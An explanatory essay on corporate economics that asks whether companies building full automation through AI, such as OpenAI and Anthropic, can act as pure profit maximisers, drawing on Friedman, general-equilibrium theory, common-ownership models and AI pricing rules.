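# Whether firms building full automation can be pure profit maximisers

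## What it means to maximise profit, and which firms are building full automation

Full automation is a state in which AI systems and machines can do nearly all paid work at lower cost than people. No economy has reached it, but several companies are building technology that could bring it about. The best known are frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Economics textbooks usually treat a company as a profit maximiser, a firm that always picks the action with the highest expected value of present and future profit. A pure profit maximiser gives weight to nothing else. Whether these companies are, or could become, pure profit maximisers affects what they will do when profit and the public good conflict.

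Profit and public safety can conflict when a company has a model that would sell well but might be dangerous. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warned that the demands of a listed company may interfere with safety decisions that could hurt the share price, such as holding back a risky model. A pure profit maximiser would count harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, only to the extent that courts, customers or regulators made it pay. Public safety would then depend entirely on those outside pressures. If a company also cares about the public for the public's own sake, its founders, charter and board matter too.

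The answer also matters for policy. Lydia Nottingham's blog post *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* contrasts two approaches. Governments could treat AI developers as profit maximisers, make them carry liability and insurance for the harm they cause, and subsidise innovation separately. Or governments could treat them as public-interest bodies and spare them those costs, which would let a company cite its mission to escape liability.

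### Motive, legal duty and behaviour

Calling a company a profit maximiser can mean that the people in charge want only profit, that the directors have a legal duty to pursue it, or that the firm acts as if profit were its only goal. The third can be true whatever the managers think and whatever the charter requires.

Suppose a company finishes a model in March and its testers ask for two more months. The chief executive cares about safety and would like to wait, and the charter allows the directors to do so. But a rival is about to release something similar and the company has to raise money in April, so the directors release the model in March. The company has done what a pure profit maximiser would have done, even though no law required it and none of the people deciding wanted profit for its own sake.

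Emails and interviews are evidence of a firm's motives, charters and statutes are evidence of its legal duties, and its decisions are evidence of its behaviour. Behaviour is what affects everyone else, but nobody has yet seen a company own a technology that can do most paid work, so there is no record of how one would behave. Motive and legal duty have to serve as imperfect predictors.

Both motive and legal duty are hard to judge. On the day of Anthropic's listing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of an "obsession with safety", while NPR put each of the seven co-founders' stakes at more than $20 billion. One person can be motivated by both safety and money. As for legal duty, the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety. On paper that is far from profit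 maximisation. But the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued in 2024 that unusual governance structures leave open who will hold the board to its mission. If nobody does, the duty binds only directors who already want to keep it.

### The case for profit maximisation

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of profit as a duty in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and must run it as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's interest requires is spending shareholders' money if returns fall, customers' money if prices rise and workers' money if wages drop. The executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend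 it, and Friedman held that both jobs belong to elected governments. He also doubted that skill at running a business equips anyone to choose social goals.

Friedman rejected the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for legislation. In his view, people who say so have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by democratic ones. That answer is strong where voters have considered a question and decided it, but weaker where a technology moves faster than any legislature, because the absence of a law may then mean only that nobody has considered the question yet.

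Friedman's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Elrick and Thies point out that the title's exact wording appears nowhere else in his writings. His premise is that managers owe loyalty to the owners, so they should pursue profit only if the owners want it. He allowed that people may found a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, and that its manager should then serve that purpose. He also had no objection to a sole proprietor giving up income for a cause, because the proprietor is spending his own money. By this reasoning, a manager who delays a model is not obviously betraying investors who bought shares in a company with a declared public purpose.

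Friedman thought that a proprietor's good works would have only minor side effects on customers and employees, because proprietors seldom have monopoly power. We can't assume the same of a founder who controls one of the few frontier AI companies.

Friedman's executive is not a pure profit maximiser either. He must compete "without deception or fraud", whereas a pure profit maximiser would commit a profitable fraud that nobody would ever discover.

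Friedman took it for granted that owners generally want money, but some owners are more patient than others, and some love risk. Fisher separation, named after Irving Fisher, who set out the idea in *The Theory of Interest* (1930), explains why these differences need not matter. Suppose a company has two equal owners and $100 million in cash, which it can either pay out today or invest in a project that returns $120 million next year. One owner wants to spend now and the other is saving for old age. If anyone can borrow or lend at 10%, next year's $120 million is worth 120/1.1, or about $109 million, today. Both owners therefore prefer the project. Even the impatient one can borrow about $54.5 million today against her $60 million half of the proceeds, which is more than the $50 million she would get from a payout.

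The general argument takes one line of algebra. Let an owner hold a share *s* of a firm whose plan pays y₀ today and y₁ next year (either can be negative, for an investment). The interest rate is *r*, and the owner's other wealth, including the value of future wages, is *w*. What the owner can spend today, c₀, and next year, c₁, must satisfy

c₀ + c₁/(1 + r) = w + s × [y₀ + y₁/(1 + r)]

The firm's plan appears only in the square bracket, which is the present value of its profit. When that value is larger, every owner can buy everything they could before, and more. So all the owners, whatever their tastes, prefer the plan with the largest present value, and the manager does not need to know anything about them to choose it.

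The conditions are visible in the same line:

- The firm must be a price taker, too small for its decisions to change any market price. Otherwise its plan would also move *r*, *w* and the prices of the things that owners buy.
- Owners must be able to borrow and lend freely at the same rate. Once the future is uncertain, they must also be able to trade away the risks that the firm's plan creates for them.
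- Owners must care about the plan only through the money it brings them. If it also affects their safety, their health or their conscience, the bracket leaves something out.

Where these conditions hold, the case for profit maximisation is very strong, because the owners themselves want it. All of these conditions would be less likely to hold for a company that could replace most paid labour.

### Profit sacrifice

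Whether a company follows profit or its mission matters in practice only when the two would lead to different actions. The informative cases involve profit sacrifice, meaning a decision that lowers expected long-run profit even after counting its effects on reputation, regulation and hiring. The requirement to count these effects is the most important part of the definition, and it makes sacrifice very hard to observe.

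In the earlier example, testers want to hold a model for two months. If the directors agree, the delay might cost $500 million in sales. But it may also bring in $350 million of business from cautious banks and save $200 million that the company would have spent replacing researchers who would have quit over a hasty release. On these invented numbers, waiting earns the company $50 million, and lenient treatment from a grateful regulator would add to the gain. An outsider who sees only the lost sales may call the delay a sacrifice, but a company with no interest in public safety would have waited as well.

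Friedman made the same point about a large employer that pays for amenities in a small town. The spending may attract better workers, lower the wage bill and reduce theft and sabotage. In such cases, he called social responsibility a "cloak" for decisions that the company's own interest already justified. Nottingham gives the current example of Google letting students use its AI for free. This looked generous, but an acquaintance objected that Google is simply maximising profit. A reader of the post agreed, saying that Adobe had given him free Photoshop at university and that he was still paying for it every month twenty years later.

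Financial losses are weak evidence about whether a firm maximises profit, because a profit maximiser also counts future profit. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all been losing more money than they made. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the company's huge purchases of computing power, made on relatively small revenue, to a belief in "universal prosperity". That may well be his reason, but a pure profit maximiser who expected the same growth in demand would make the same purchases.

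Differences in belief also make it hard to tell from a firm's actions whether it maximises profit. A profit maximiser pursues the highest *expected* profit, so two firms with identical aims can act differently if their forecasts differ, and a decision that lost money may still have been an attempt to maximise profit. The date of a decision and what managers expected at the time therefore matter more for judging a firm's aims than how the decision turned out.

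The clearest evidence that a company is sacrificing profit comes from actions that don't bring the usual rewards. A safety measure that it keeps secret can't win customers or impress regulators, though it may still prevent a lawsuit. Internal forecasts are also evidence if they show that managers expected to lose money and went ahead anyway. Outsiders are least likely to see this kind of evidence, so the public record probably underrepresents real sacrifices relative to gestures that cost little.

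### The firms and what they aim at

The main American developers of frontier models are OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with them under different company law.

Few of these companies name full automation as their goal. OpenAI comes close. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and in its charter OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a little less than full automation because it covers most work rather than nearly all of it. The definition also leaves out cost, and a system could outperform people yet be too expensive to replace them. The charter also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which no pure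 profit maximiser could sincerely adopt.

Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, with no mention of work, but Amodei has described the technology he expects as a "datacenter full of geniuses". In *Transformative AI and Firms*, the economists Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) interpret this phrase as AI that surpasses human intellectual capacities in most domains. Such AI would be able to do an accountant's job more readily than a plumber's. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind laboratory until August 2026 and is now Alphabet's chief scientist, wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and felt it was "close at hand", according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, wrote in July 2025 that his company wanted to give everyone a personal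 superintelligence, and contrasted this with the aim of automating all valuable work, which he ascribed to others in the industry. Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the declared aim of understanding the universe.

The plainest statement comes from a much smaller company, Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI models can learn to do jobs. In *Mechanize, Inc*, its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that their products would enable "the full automation of the economy". They gave both a commercial and a public reason. Workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide, a market they called "absurdly large", and they said automation could bring abundance and higher living standards. (The market figures value labour at today's wages, as a price taker would.) Mechanize does not train frontier models itself, but its work feeds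 into them. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, Google was in talks in August 2026 to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion.

The frontier companies differ more in legal form than in their talk of benefiting humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Each also has a mission guardian, a body with power over the company that exists to protect its stated purpose. OpenAI's is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most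 of its board under the arrangements in its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026).

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary corporations, but their founders hold shares with extra votes. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A founder with that much power can pursue aims other than profit even if the company's charter doesn't provide for them.

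| Company | Legal form | Who has control | On the stock market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board | No; its president expects it to be ready in 2027, according to Reuters |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; the seven co-founders jointly cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters | Yes, since November 2026 |
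| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes | Yes, since 2004 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Yes, since 2012 |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Ordinary corporation (Texas) | Elon Musk holds most of the votes | Yes, since 2026 |

Firms can change from one of these forms to another. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019, which became a PBC in 2025. xAI began as a PBC (HeadTopics, *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*) and is now part of an ordinary corporation. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years at the company to co-found Discovery Loop, a PBC that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. He explained that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not in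 its purest financial interest (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop.

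## Theory: what profit means to a firm large enough to move every price

The textbook argument for maximising profit applies only to firms that take prices as given. A company whose AI could do most paid work would change wages, rents, interest rates and the price of most things people buy. To study such a company, economists need general equilibrium, an analysis of all markets at once in which one firm's choices can change prices everywhere. In that setting, which plan maximises profit depends on the good used to measure profit, and the owners may have good reasons to disagree about which good to use.

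### Profit in bread and profit in land

In a hypothetical economy with two goods, bread and land, a very large firm can choose between two plans. Under plan A, it earns 100 loaves and a plot of land costs 2 loaves, so its profit would buy 50 plots. Under plan B, it earns 120 loaves but raises the price of land to 3 loaves, so its profit would buy only 40 plots. Plan B's profit is 20% higher measured in bread but 20% lower measured in land.

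The numeraire is the good in which economists count all prices and profits. The choice of numeraire does not change which plan is most profitable for a price taker, a firm whose plans do not affect prices. Suppose plan A earns 100 loaves of bread and plan B earns 120. If a plot of land costs 2 loaves under either plan, A earns 50 plots and B earns 60, so B is more profitable in both bread and land. But a large firm's choice of plan can change the price of land. If a plot costs 2 loaves under plan A and 3 under plan B, A earns 50 plots and B earns 40, so A is now more profitable in land.

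Measuring profit in dollars doesn't help. If the central bank keeps the price of a loaf at $1, plan A earns $100 and plan B earns $120. If it instead keeps the price of a plot at $2, a loaf costs $1 under plan A but only 67 cents under plan B, so plan A earns $100 and plan B earns $80. The firm's choice would depend on which price the central bank stabilised, even though the bread and land available to everyone under each plan would be the same whichever price it was.

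Adjusting for inflation doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose how much weight the price index gives to land. Suppose an owner lives off the profit and always spends a fraction *a* of it on land. Plan B gives her 1.2 times as much profit measured in bread, but it raises her cost of living by a factor of 1.5 to the power *a*. Plan B is better for her only if *a* is below about 45%. An owner who spends half her income on land should prefer the plan that earns less profit measured in bread.

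Gabszewicz and Vial (1972), in *Oligopoly "A la cournot" in a general equilibrium analysis*, study large firms that compete across a whole economy. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and prices then adjust until every market clears. Azar and Vives (2021), in *General Equilibrium Oligopoly and Ownership Structure*, explain that when firms in such an economy maximise profit, the outcome for the whole economy, including what firms produce, depends on the numeraire, an arbitrary choice of accounting unit. Economists have mostly avoided the problem by assuming that owners care about only one good, or that every firm is small relative to the economy. Neither assumption suits a company that aims at full automation, because its owners would care about many things that money buys and the company would be large relative to the economy.

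### Why the owners disagree

Under Fisher separation, all of a firm's owners want the most profitable plan. This fails for a firm large enough to move every price, because its plan also changes its owners' wages, the interest rate, the prices they pay and the value of everything else they own. The most profitable plan can therefore leave some shareholders poorer.

The table covers five people who each own 1% of the bread-and-land firm. The figures for wages and the rival firm are invented for the example.

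| Owner of 1% of the firm | Plan A | Plan B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys only bread | 1 loaf | 1.2 loaves | B |
| Buys only land | 0.5 plots | 0.4 plots | A |
| Buys only bread and has a job, whose wage plan B cuts from 10 loaves to 8 | 11 loaves | 9.2 loaves | A |
| Buys only bread and owns 1% of a rival, whose profit plan B cuts from 80 loaves to 50 | 1.8 loaves | 1.7 loaves | A |
| Buys only bread and owns one plot of land | 3 loaves | 4.2 loaves | B |

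For a company pursuing full automation, the most important case is the owner who also has a job. Plan B adds 20 loaves to the firm's profit and takes 2 loaves from her wage, so she would need to own 10% of the firm to break even, and few employees own that much. A founder with a multi-billion-dollar stake can ignore the wage, but someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund probably can't.

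Such conflicting preferences are hard to turn into a single instruction for managers. The economist Kenneth Arrow faced this problem when he tried to extend the theory of the firm to several owners. Azar and Vives note that the attempt led him to his impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

### Maximising the owners' welfare instead

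Azar and Vives propose that the firm should maximise a weighted average of its owners' utilities, where the weights measure how much influence each owner has over the firm. The economist Julio Rotemberg had suggested this objective in 1984. The utility an owner gets from her income depends on what she can buy with it, which would not change if every price and every income doubled. Only relative prices matter to her, so the choice of numeraire does not affect the firm's objective.

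In the simplest version of their model there is one consumer good and a number *J* of equal firms. Workers own no shares, and owners do no work. Each owner puts part of her wealth into one firm and spreads the remaining fraction φ evenly across all the firms, as an index fund would. If influence is proportional to shares, the weighted average reduces to a simple rule. Each firm maximises its own profit plus λ times the profits of all its rivals, where

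λ = (2 − φ)φ / [(1 − φ)²J + (2 − φ)φ]

and the firm measures all profits in the consumer good. With four firms and owners who spread half of their wealth, λ is 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. Managers would then treat a dollar earned by a rival as worth 43 cents to their own shareholders. If owners don't diversify at all, λ is 0 and the firm simply maximises its own profit. If they diversify completely, λ is 1 and the four firms behave like a single monopoly.

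The workers pay for this. In the model, the gap between what an extra worker produces and what she earns, as a fraction of her wage, is

[1 + λ(J − 1)] / (J × η)

where η is the percentage by which people work more when real wages rise by 1%. Azar and Vives cite an estimate of 0.59 for η. With four firms and undiversified owners, the formula implies that workers earn about 70% of what they add to output. With owners who spread half of their wealth the figure drops to 51%, and with fully diversified owners it drops to 37%. When a firm hires fewer people, it holds down wages at all the other firms too, and a diversified owner collects the benefit from every one of them.

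A firm that serves its owners' whole welfare can still be bad for everyone else, so who owns it matters as much as its objective. The owners in the model do no work, so they lose nothing when wages fall. If everybody worked and owned an equal share of every firm, the same rule would produce an efficient economy, because nobody would gain by pushing down their own wages.

Diversified ownership is also not always bad for workers. In a version of the model with several industries, a firm that hires more people raises demand for other industries' products. Shareholders who also own those industries want the firm to take this into account, so wages and employment can rise with diversification. Azar and Vives find that this happens when people's willingness to work responds strongly to wages and consumers can't easily substitute one industry's products for another's.

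These wage figures do not apply to an automated economy, because labour is the only input in the model and full automation would make it the input that firms need least. The argument about objectives still applies, since it depends only on a firm being large enough to change prices that its owners care about.

A serious weakness of this remedy is that somebody has to set the weights. Azar and Vives make them proportional to shares and defend this by pointing to models in which rival managers compete for shareholders' votes. In a company such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, it's not clear why a manager would give any weight to anyone else, so maximising the owners' welfare might just mean doing what the founder wants.

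Weights also require a way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Suppose two people each own half of the bread-and-land firm, and one wants bread while the other wants land. Moving from plan A to plan B gives the first owner 60 loaves instead of 50 and the second 20 plots instead of 25. If a loaf for the first counts as much as a plot for the second, plan B is better, because the gain is 10 and the loss is 5. But if a plot counts as much as three loaves, the loss is equivalent to 15 loaves and plan A is better. This is the numeraire problem again, except that the exchange rate is now between people as well as goods. The problem doesn't arise in the basic model, because all owners want the same good and value it in the same way. Azar and Vives acknowledge that in general their objective depends on the size of the utilities as well as on how each owner ranks the plans.

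### When shareholders do agree

Weights would be unnecessary if the shareholders agreed. *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025) surveys fifty years of research on when they do. It distinguishes four tests of agreement, which combine two questions. The first is whether shareholders judge a plan before trading begins, when changing it still moves prices, or after the market has closed, when it can't. The second is whether each shareholder has a veto or they decide as a group, in which the winners can compensate the losers. A plan passes most easily if the market has closed and compensation is possible. An AI company choosing what kind of system to build is closer to the harder case of a plan judged before trading, because its choice will move prices that its shareholders have yet to face.

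The best-known result in favour of profit is in Oliver Hart's *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (1979). Hart studied an economy that grows by adding copies of the same consumers. Fixed costs limit how many firms can operate at any given size of economy, but the number grows with the population. Each firm's share of total output therefore shrinks towards zero, and so does its effect on prices. Once the economy is large enough, a higher market value makes all of a firm's original shareholders better off.

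Hart noted that shareholders who agree that the firm should maximise its value may still disagree about which plan will do it, especially when the market doesn't price the relevant risks. Zierhut and Hara add that the result requires each plan to lead to a single possible set of prices, which holds only for a few special kinds of preferences. More importantly, Hart's theorem describes what happens as firms become negligibly small, and a company that took over a growing share of the world's work would be moving in the opposite direction.

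Even a small firm faces a further problem. Profit is the market value of future output minus the cost of producing it, and future output has a market value only if people can trade something that pays off in the same circumstances. Economists call financial markets incomplete when some risks have no such asset. For example, a plan might pay off only if AI can replace most accountants by 2035 and regulators allow it, but no share, bond or insurance policy pays out in exactly that case. Two shareholders who agree on the probability may still disagree on what a dollar would be worth to them if it happened, and so value the plan differently. Zierhut and Hara conclude that in incomplete markets profit maximisation "is not a well-defined concept".

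They do find conditions under which shareholders unanimously support maximising profit. The most instructive result assumes that other assets already cover every outcome the firm could produce, and that every consumer in the economy is one of the firm's original shareholders. A firm that maximises profit while taking prices as given then passes the group test, even before trading begins. But if some consumers own no shares, the shareholders of a firm large enough to move prices can do better by moving them at the outsiders' expense.

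### A small chance of catastrophe

The plans so far have differed only in what the owners could buy, but plans can also differ in how likely the owners are to survive. Suppose releasing a new model had a 1% chance of destroying a company, and would add 2% to the value of its shares if the company survived. The expected value after the release would be 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 times the old value, so a company maximising expected share value would release the model. In general, a release that adds a fraction *g* raises expected value whenever the chance of ruin is below *g*/(1 + *g*), which here is just under 2%. Ten such releases would raise expected value by about 10%, with an almost 10% chance of destroying the company.

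If the danger is a ruinous lawsuit, most shareholders should take the bet, because they can lose only what they paid for the shares and can own other things. But if whatever destroys the company also destroys the rest of the economy, an owner with a fraction *f* of her wealth in the company can expect the release to multiply her wealth by 0.99 × (1 + 0.02*f*), which is a gain only if *f* is more than half. An investor with 1% of her wealth in the company would gain 0.02% in the good case and run a 1% risk of losing everything, which is a bad trade even if she cares only about money.

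The share price may not reflect any of this. The same accident would wipe out the value of every other company too, so the 1% discount applies to all shares. Measured against a stock market index, the company would rise by the full 2%. A board that judged the release by the company's performance against the market would ignore the discount, because it would be using the index as the numeraire instead of land or bread.

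Money is also the least of what the owners would lose if the accident killed them. Assume that an owner has all her wealth in the company and that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to her wellbeing. Let W be her wealth, and let W₀ be the wealth at which she would be indifferent between living and dying. She should accept the release only if

0.99 × ln(1.02 × W/W₀) > ln(W/W₀)

and this holds only when W is less than about seven times W₀. Anyone with a comfortable life should refuse, and the richer she is, the more firmly she should refuse, because another 2% adds so little to a life she already values highly. The result depends on how fast the benefit of money tails off. But with any plausible version, a billionaire founder who expects to share everyone else's fate has a much stronger reason for caution than the share-value test implies.

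Companies do tell investors about dangers on this scale. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic employee put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. This is one person's estimate for AI as a whole, so it can't be weighed against the gain from any single release, but it suggests that the 1% in the example is not absurd.

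An owner's welfare can also favour speed, since someone with an incurable disease may want the company to hurry in case its AI finds a cure, even if hurrying lowers the value of her shares. A firm that served its owners' welfare would still have no reason of its own to protect people who owned none of it. It would avoid an accident that killed everyone, including its owners, but it might tolerate one that shut down hospitals in a country where none of them lived, unless a court or a government made it pay.

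### What money would be worth after full automation

OpenAI raised a basic doubt about profit in the operating agreement of the for-profit arm it created in 2019. It told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reported. The agreement also put the mission above any obligation to make a profit, according to the text that Not For Private Gain quotes. The arm capped investors' returns, with everything above the cap going to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would generate orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff.

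A company pursuing full automation would make its largest profits in the world where the value of those profits is least certain. Suppose an ambitious plan pays $1 billion if full automation arrives, which has a 20% chance, and nothing otherwise. A modest plan pays $150 million either way. The ambitious plan has the higher expected profit, at $200 million. Now suppose a dollar after full automation would be worth half as much to the owners as a dollar today, because machines would make most things cheaply and the owners would already have plenty. In today's dollars, the ambitious plan is then worth $100 million to them and the modest plan $135 million.

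If wages collapsed and people had to live on what they owned, a dollar of dividends might instead be worth twice as much as today. The ambitious plan would then be worth $400 million and the modest one $180 million. An owner who fears for her job could reasonably buy shares in the company that threatens it, as insurance. Or a government might tax away most of the profit, and neither calculation would apply. Owners can't use market prices to find out which of them is right, because no asset pays out only after full automation. This is an extreme case of the incomplete-markets problem, since it concerns most of what the company might ever earn.

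The warning is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI expected money to lose its value. A company gives up little by adding a caution to an investment document, and the caution may protect it from lawsuits. Investors put their money in anyway. OpenAI's later arrangements also rely on money keeping its value. When OpenAI removed the cap on returns in October 2025, it gave every holder ordinary stock and gave its foundation the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right is worth having only if shares still have value in 2040.

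### Are today's firms still small enough?

A defender of the textbook can reply that all of this concerns an imagined future company, and that today's firms are close enough to price takers. The figures mostly support this. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Four quarters at the latest rate would come to about $67 billion, which is about 0.2% of the somewhat more than $30 trillion the American economy produces a year. This share overstates Anthropic's weight, because gross domestic product leaves out what firms spend on supplies from other firms, and because Anthropic also sells abroad.

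The numeraire problem is negligible for a firm of this size. If the firm in the bread-and-land example could raise the price of land by only 0.1%, plan B would earn 20% more in bread and 19.9% more in land, so every owner who cared only about income from the firm would choose it.

A firm that is small relative to the whole economy can still have great influence in a single market. Azar and Vives point out that General Motors and Walmart never employed more than 1% of American workers, yet had great influence in many local labour markets. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which is more than 2% of a year's American output. The spending will be spread over several years, but it is concentrated on a narrow range of goods, such as chips and data centres, and could plausibly move their prices. This would matter little to Anthropic's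 owners as consumers, since few people buy server chips, but it would matter to those who also own shares in chipmakers.

Diversified owners are the bigger gap in the textbook's defence of profit maximisation, because they may not want even a small firm to maximise its own profit. If an index fund investor has 1% of her wealth in a company, a decision that raises its shares by 2% adds 0.02% to her wealth. She loses money overall if the decision also lowers the value of everything else she owns by slightly more than 0.02%. Azar and Vives prove more generally that, as the number of industries grows and each firm becomes negligible, firms return to maximising their own profit only if their owners stay sufficiently undiversified. Owners who hold a little of everything still want each firm to serve their whole portfolio, however small the firm.

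Managers may not actually do this. Azar and Vives calculate that, if shareholders' influence is proportional to their shares, the average weight that the 1,500 largest American firms should give to the profits of others in their industry rose from 0.41 in 1985 to 0.72 in 2017. These figures are inferred from shareholders' portfolios and don't show what managers decided. Azar and Vives also cite a study of breakfast cereal makers that found a large potential effect of common ownership on prices but no actual effect. The argument is also weaker for a founder-controlled company whose founders have most of their wealth in it.

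The reply also doesn't address danger, because the harm a firm can do need not be proportional to its revenue. A company with 0.2% of national output can barely affect the price of land, but it could release a model that helps somebody build a weapon.

Because a profit maximiser also counts future profit, it needs a way to value the years in which it may no longer be small. In January 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could make "literally trillions of dollars per year", as Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reported. A company earning $3 trillion a year would take in the equivalent of about a tenth of today's American output. Before Anthropic's listing, the Los Angeles Times reported estimates of its value as high as $2 trillion, or about thirty times its annual revenue at the latest rate. Investors who pay that much are paying mostly for profits that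 the company hasn't made yet. If those profits turn out large enough to justify the price, a good part of them may come when the company is too large for its managers to work out what to do from the textbook rule.

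## Theory: how an AI seller's aims change its prices and its pace

Even if a company's owners disagree about what it should maximise, its managers have to set a price. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) take the company's aims as given and work out the price that follows. Their International Monetary Fund working paper models a single firm that owns an AI able to do certain jobs as well as the people who do them now. The firm knows that its choices will affect wages and prices. The numeraire problem doesn't arise because the firm's owners do no work and buy only one good.

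The price also determines the pace of automation. Employers will use little AI if it costs nearly as much as a worker, and a lot if it costs half as much.

### From profit to a wider set of aims

The firm's objective has three parts. The first is the present value of its profits. The second is the welfare of households, weighted by μ. If μ is 0.5, the firm will give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for everyone else. The third is a penalty for wage losses, measured as a percentage of what each household used to earn.

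Suppose a pure profit maximiser considers selling 1% more AI. It would earn the price minus the marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, on each extra unit. But to find buyers it has to cut its price for everyone. If the elasticity of demand is ε, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by ε%, then selling 1% more requires a price cut of 1/ε%. The firm should expand until the gain on new sales equals the loss on old ones, which happens when

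(price − marginal cost) / price = 1/ε

The left-hand side is the Lerner index, a measure of how far a seller uses its market power.

A firm that cares about households weighs a price cut differently, because the money it loses goes to them. Buyers of the automated job's output pay less, but people who still do that job earn less, since they compete with AI that does identical work. The buyers' gain minus the workers' loss equals the revenue the firm gives up on its existing sales. A firm that values a household's dollar at μ therefore counts each dollar it gives up this way as a loss of only 1 − μ.

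The full rule also allows for the fact that the workers who lose are not the same people as the buyers who gain. Lehr and Restrepo call it the modified Lerner rule:

(price − marginal cost) / price = M/ε

If everyone in the automated job earns the same wage, M is

M = 1 − μ + μ × g × (n/q) + j × (average wage / this job's wage) × (n/q)

Here *n* is the amount of the work that people still do and *q* is the amount that AI does.

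- The 1 is the profit motive. For a pure profit maximiser the other terms are zero, so M = 1.
- The −μ is the gain to households from wider access, which pushes the price down towards marginal cost.
- The number *g* is the extra value that the firm puts on a dollar for the displaced workers, compared with a dollar for the average household. It is positive if they are poor, which raises the price, and negative if they are rich.
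- The number *j* is the weight on stable jobs. This term always raises the price, and raises it most for low-paid jobs, where losing a given sum is a larger percentage cut. It ignores whatever the same workers gain as customers.

The same rule would follow if μ came from the preferences of shareholders instead of managers.

A firm can have a positive *j* without caring about workers. Lehr and Restrepo note that a firm might penalise wage losses to reduce public discontent. A pure profit maximiser might do the same, so slowing down to protect jobs doesn't necessarily sacrifice profit.

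### The long run

Suppose everyone has left the automated job, a unit of AI costs $1 to supply, and ε is 3, the value Lehr and Restrepo use. With no workers left to protect, *n* is zero and M is 1 − μ. The pure profit maximiser has a Lerner index of 1/3 and charges $1.50, which is 50% above cost. A firm that would give up $1 of profit for $2 of social value has an index of 1/6 and charges $1.20, which is 20% above cost.

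At $1.20 the firm sells almost twice as much AI as it would at $1.50. The firm earns $78 for every $100 that the pure profit maximiser would earn, and buyers gain $84. It stops at $1.20 because a further small cut would give buyers less than $2 for each $1 of profit lost. The firm would be giving up 22% of its profit, unless the extra customers bring in enough profit later to make up for it.

### The first years

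To study the period when workers still compete with the AI, Lehr and Restrepo use American survey data on 525 occupations. For each occupation, they imagine an AI that can do the job at half the cost of the people in it, and assume that 4% of the remaining workers leave each year. At that rate, about half would remain after 17 years.

The pure profit maximiser starts with a markup of about 32%. The markup is below 50% because the firm competes with the remaining workers, and it raises its price as they leave. The firm that also values the gains to households starts at about 15% and raises its markup to 20%.

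The table's pay figures and 39% markup are calculated from their formulas. If AI costs half the old wage to supply and sells at a 32% markup, its price is 66% of the old wage, and people who do the same work have to accept that rate.

| What the firm values | Markup at the start | Workers' pay at the start, as a share of the old wage | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 66% | 50% |
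| Profit and gains to households | 15% | 58% | 20% |
| Profit and stable jobs, for a job at average pay | 39% | 69% | 50% |
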